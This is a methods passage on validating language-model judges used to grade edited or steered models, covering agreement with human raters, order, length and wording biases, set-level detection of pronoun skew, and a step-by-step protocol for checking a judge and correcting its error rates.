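In the healthcare review, the median κ across ten studies was 0.78. Stronger models do better, at least on matching entries, where GPT-4o mini scored 0.74 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.87.

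How well people agree with each other matters as much as how well a model judge agrees with them. If two people agree only moderately, we can't expect the judge to agree closely with both, and the question may be too vague. Careful questions can get very consistent answers. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. If a judge disagreed much with raters like these, the raters' inconsistency probably wouldn't be the reason.

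These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern tasks with fairly definite answers. I am wary of assuming that a judge that can grade legal answers can also grade partly incoherent text from an edited model.

It also matters whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law*, people accepted but the judge rejected 10.8% of all answers, while the reverse happened for only 0.9%, so the judge would put the share of correct answers at 62.1% instead of 72.0%. It could, for example, reject a correct answer because it was vague. The judges in *NormasTCU* were too lenient. A constant bias would do little harm when comparing an edited model with the original. But if the edit makes answers vaguer, a judge that tends to reject vague answers will exaggerate the damage.

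### Reruns, wording, length and order

A judge may label the same text differently the second time. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to label stereotypes in model responses. When the researchers ran it twice on 200 responses with random sampling turned off, 12 of the stereotype labels changed.

The wording of the prompt also affects a model's grades. In *NormasTCU*, three models each judged the same documents with a simple prompt and with one that asked for a rationale. Agreement between a model's two sets of grades ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was higher than any model's agreement with people.

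A judge can also be almost perfectly consistent and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* found judges with a repeat reliability above 0.95 that were severely biased by the order of the answers. In the extreme case, a judge would always prefer the first of two answers, and an edited model whose answer always came second would lose every comparison. Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals this bias.

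Some judges prefer longer answers regardless of quality, which matters if the edit changes length. In Herbster and colleagues' compassion experiments, strong uniform steering lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. An evaluator can test for length bias by adding a few harmless sentences to good completions and checking whether their grades rise.

### Giving the judge the whole set

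A person or model that judges one completion at a time will miss patterns that appear only across many completions, such as every mechanic, nurse and neighbor being "he".

Herbster and colleagues found something similar with repetition in simulated conversations. Over five turns of questions about honesty, all three steering methods kept coherence close to that of the honest model. But when the researchers counted repeated sentences and phrases, they found that the model reused far more of its earlier text under uniform steering than under the best of the other methods. In the longer conversations about compassion, the judge's coherence ratings for uniform steering did decline over ten turns.

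One remedy is to show the judge many completions at once and ask whether the pronouns depend on the person. The set doesn't have to be large. If a model writes "she" and "he" equally often, five completions with a pronoun will all use the same one about 6% of the time, and ten will about 0.2% of the time. Even a hundred completions of 20 words total 2,000 words, which current models can easily process.

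An evaluator can test whether the judge detects a skew in pronouns. The evaluator takes a set of completions about neighbors and changes the pronouns to make versions with 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% "he". After shuffling each version several times, the evaluator asks the judge to describe any pattern, with no mention of pronouns in the question, and then asks what share are "he". A judge that detects a pattern only in the 100% version could still catch a complete collapse to "he", but not a strong preference for it.

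Even a judge that passes this test is a poor replacement for counting. It gives one verdict for the whole set, so checking its reliability takes many sets, and it will estimate a percentage less exactly than a program would. It is more useful to have the judge read each completion and record which pronoun, if any, refers to the person in the prompt, and then have a program add up the answers. The judge then handles the cases that simple counting gets wrong, such as a pronoun that refers to the uncle in a sentence about a grandmother.

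Reading the whole set still helps find patterns that nobody thought to count. A judge might notice that every completion turns to weddings or that every nurse is tired, and the evaluator can then write a program to measure how often this happens.

### Checking a judge on a small sample

About 200 texts are enough to find out whether a judge is usable.

1. Write separate questions for grammar, consistency, fit to the prompt and truth. State the aim of the erasure, and decide whether false statements about the erased subject count as failures.
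2. Take 50 random completions from the edited model and 50 from the unedited one. Add 20 deliberately broken texts of each of five kinds: loops, shuffled words, completions moved from another prompt, contradictions, and grandmother sentences with the wrong pronoun. Random completions alone may contain too few failures to test the judge. Since artificial damage can be easier to spot than real damage, take some of the loops and word salad from a model edited much too strongly.
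3. Remove the model names, shuffle everything and have two people label the texts independently. If they often disagree, rewrite the questions before testing the judge.
4. Adjust the judge's instructions on a separate handful of texts, then run it once on the 200.
5. Report the share it catches for each kind of damage. If it catches all 20 loops, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of similar ones. Report how many sound texts it wrongly flags, separately for each model. Calculate κ on the 100 random completions only, and print it next to the κ between the two people.
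6. Repeat the run with the same instructions, with different wording and with longer versions of some texts. If the judge compares pairs, swap their order.
7. Run the judge on the full set and correct the result for its known errors. If it catches a share c of broken texts and wrongly flags a share a of sound ones, then

   share broken = (share flagged − a) / (c − a)

If c = 0.8, a = 0.1 and a judge flags 24% of completions, then about 20% are broken. This calculation should use each model's own value of a.
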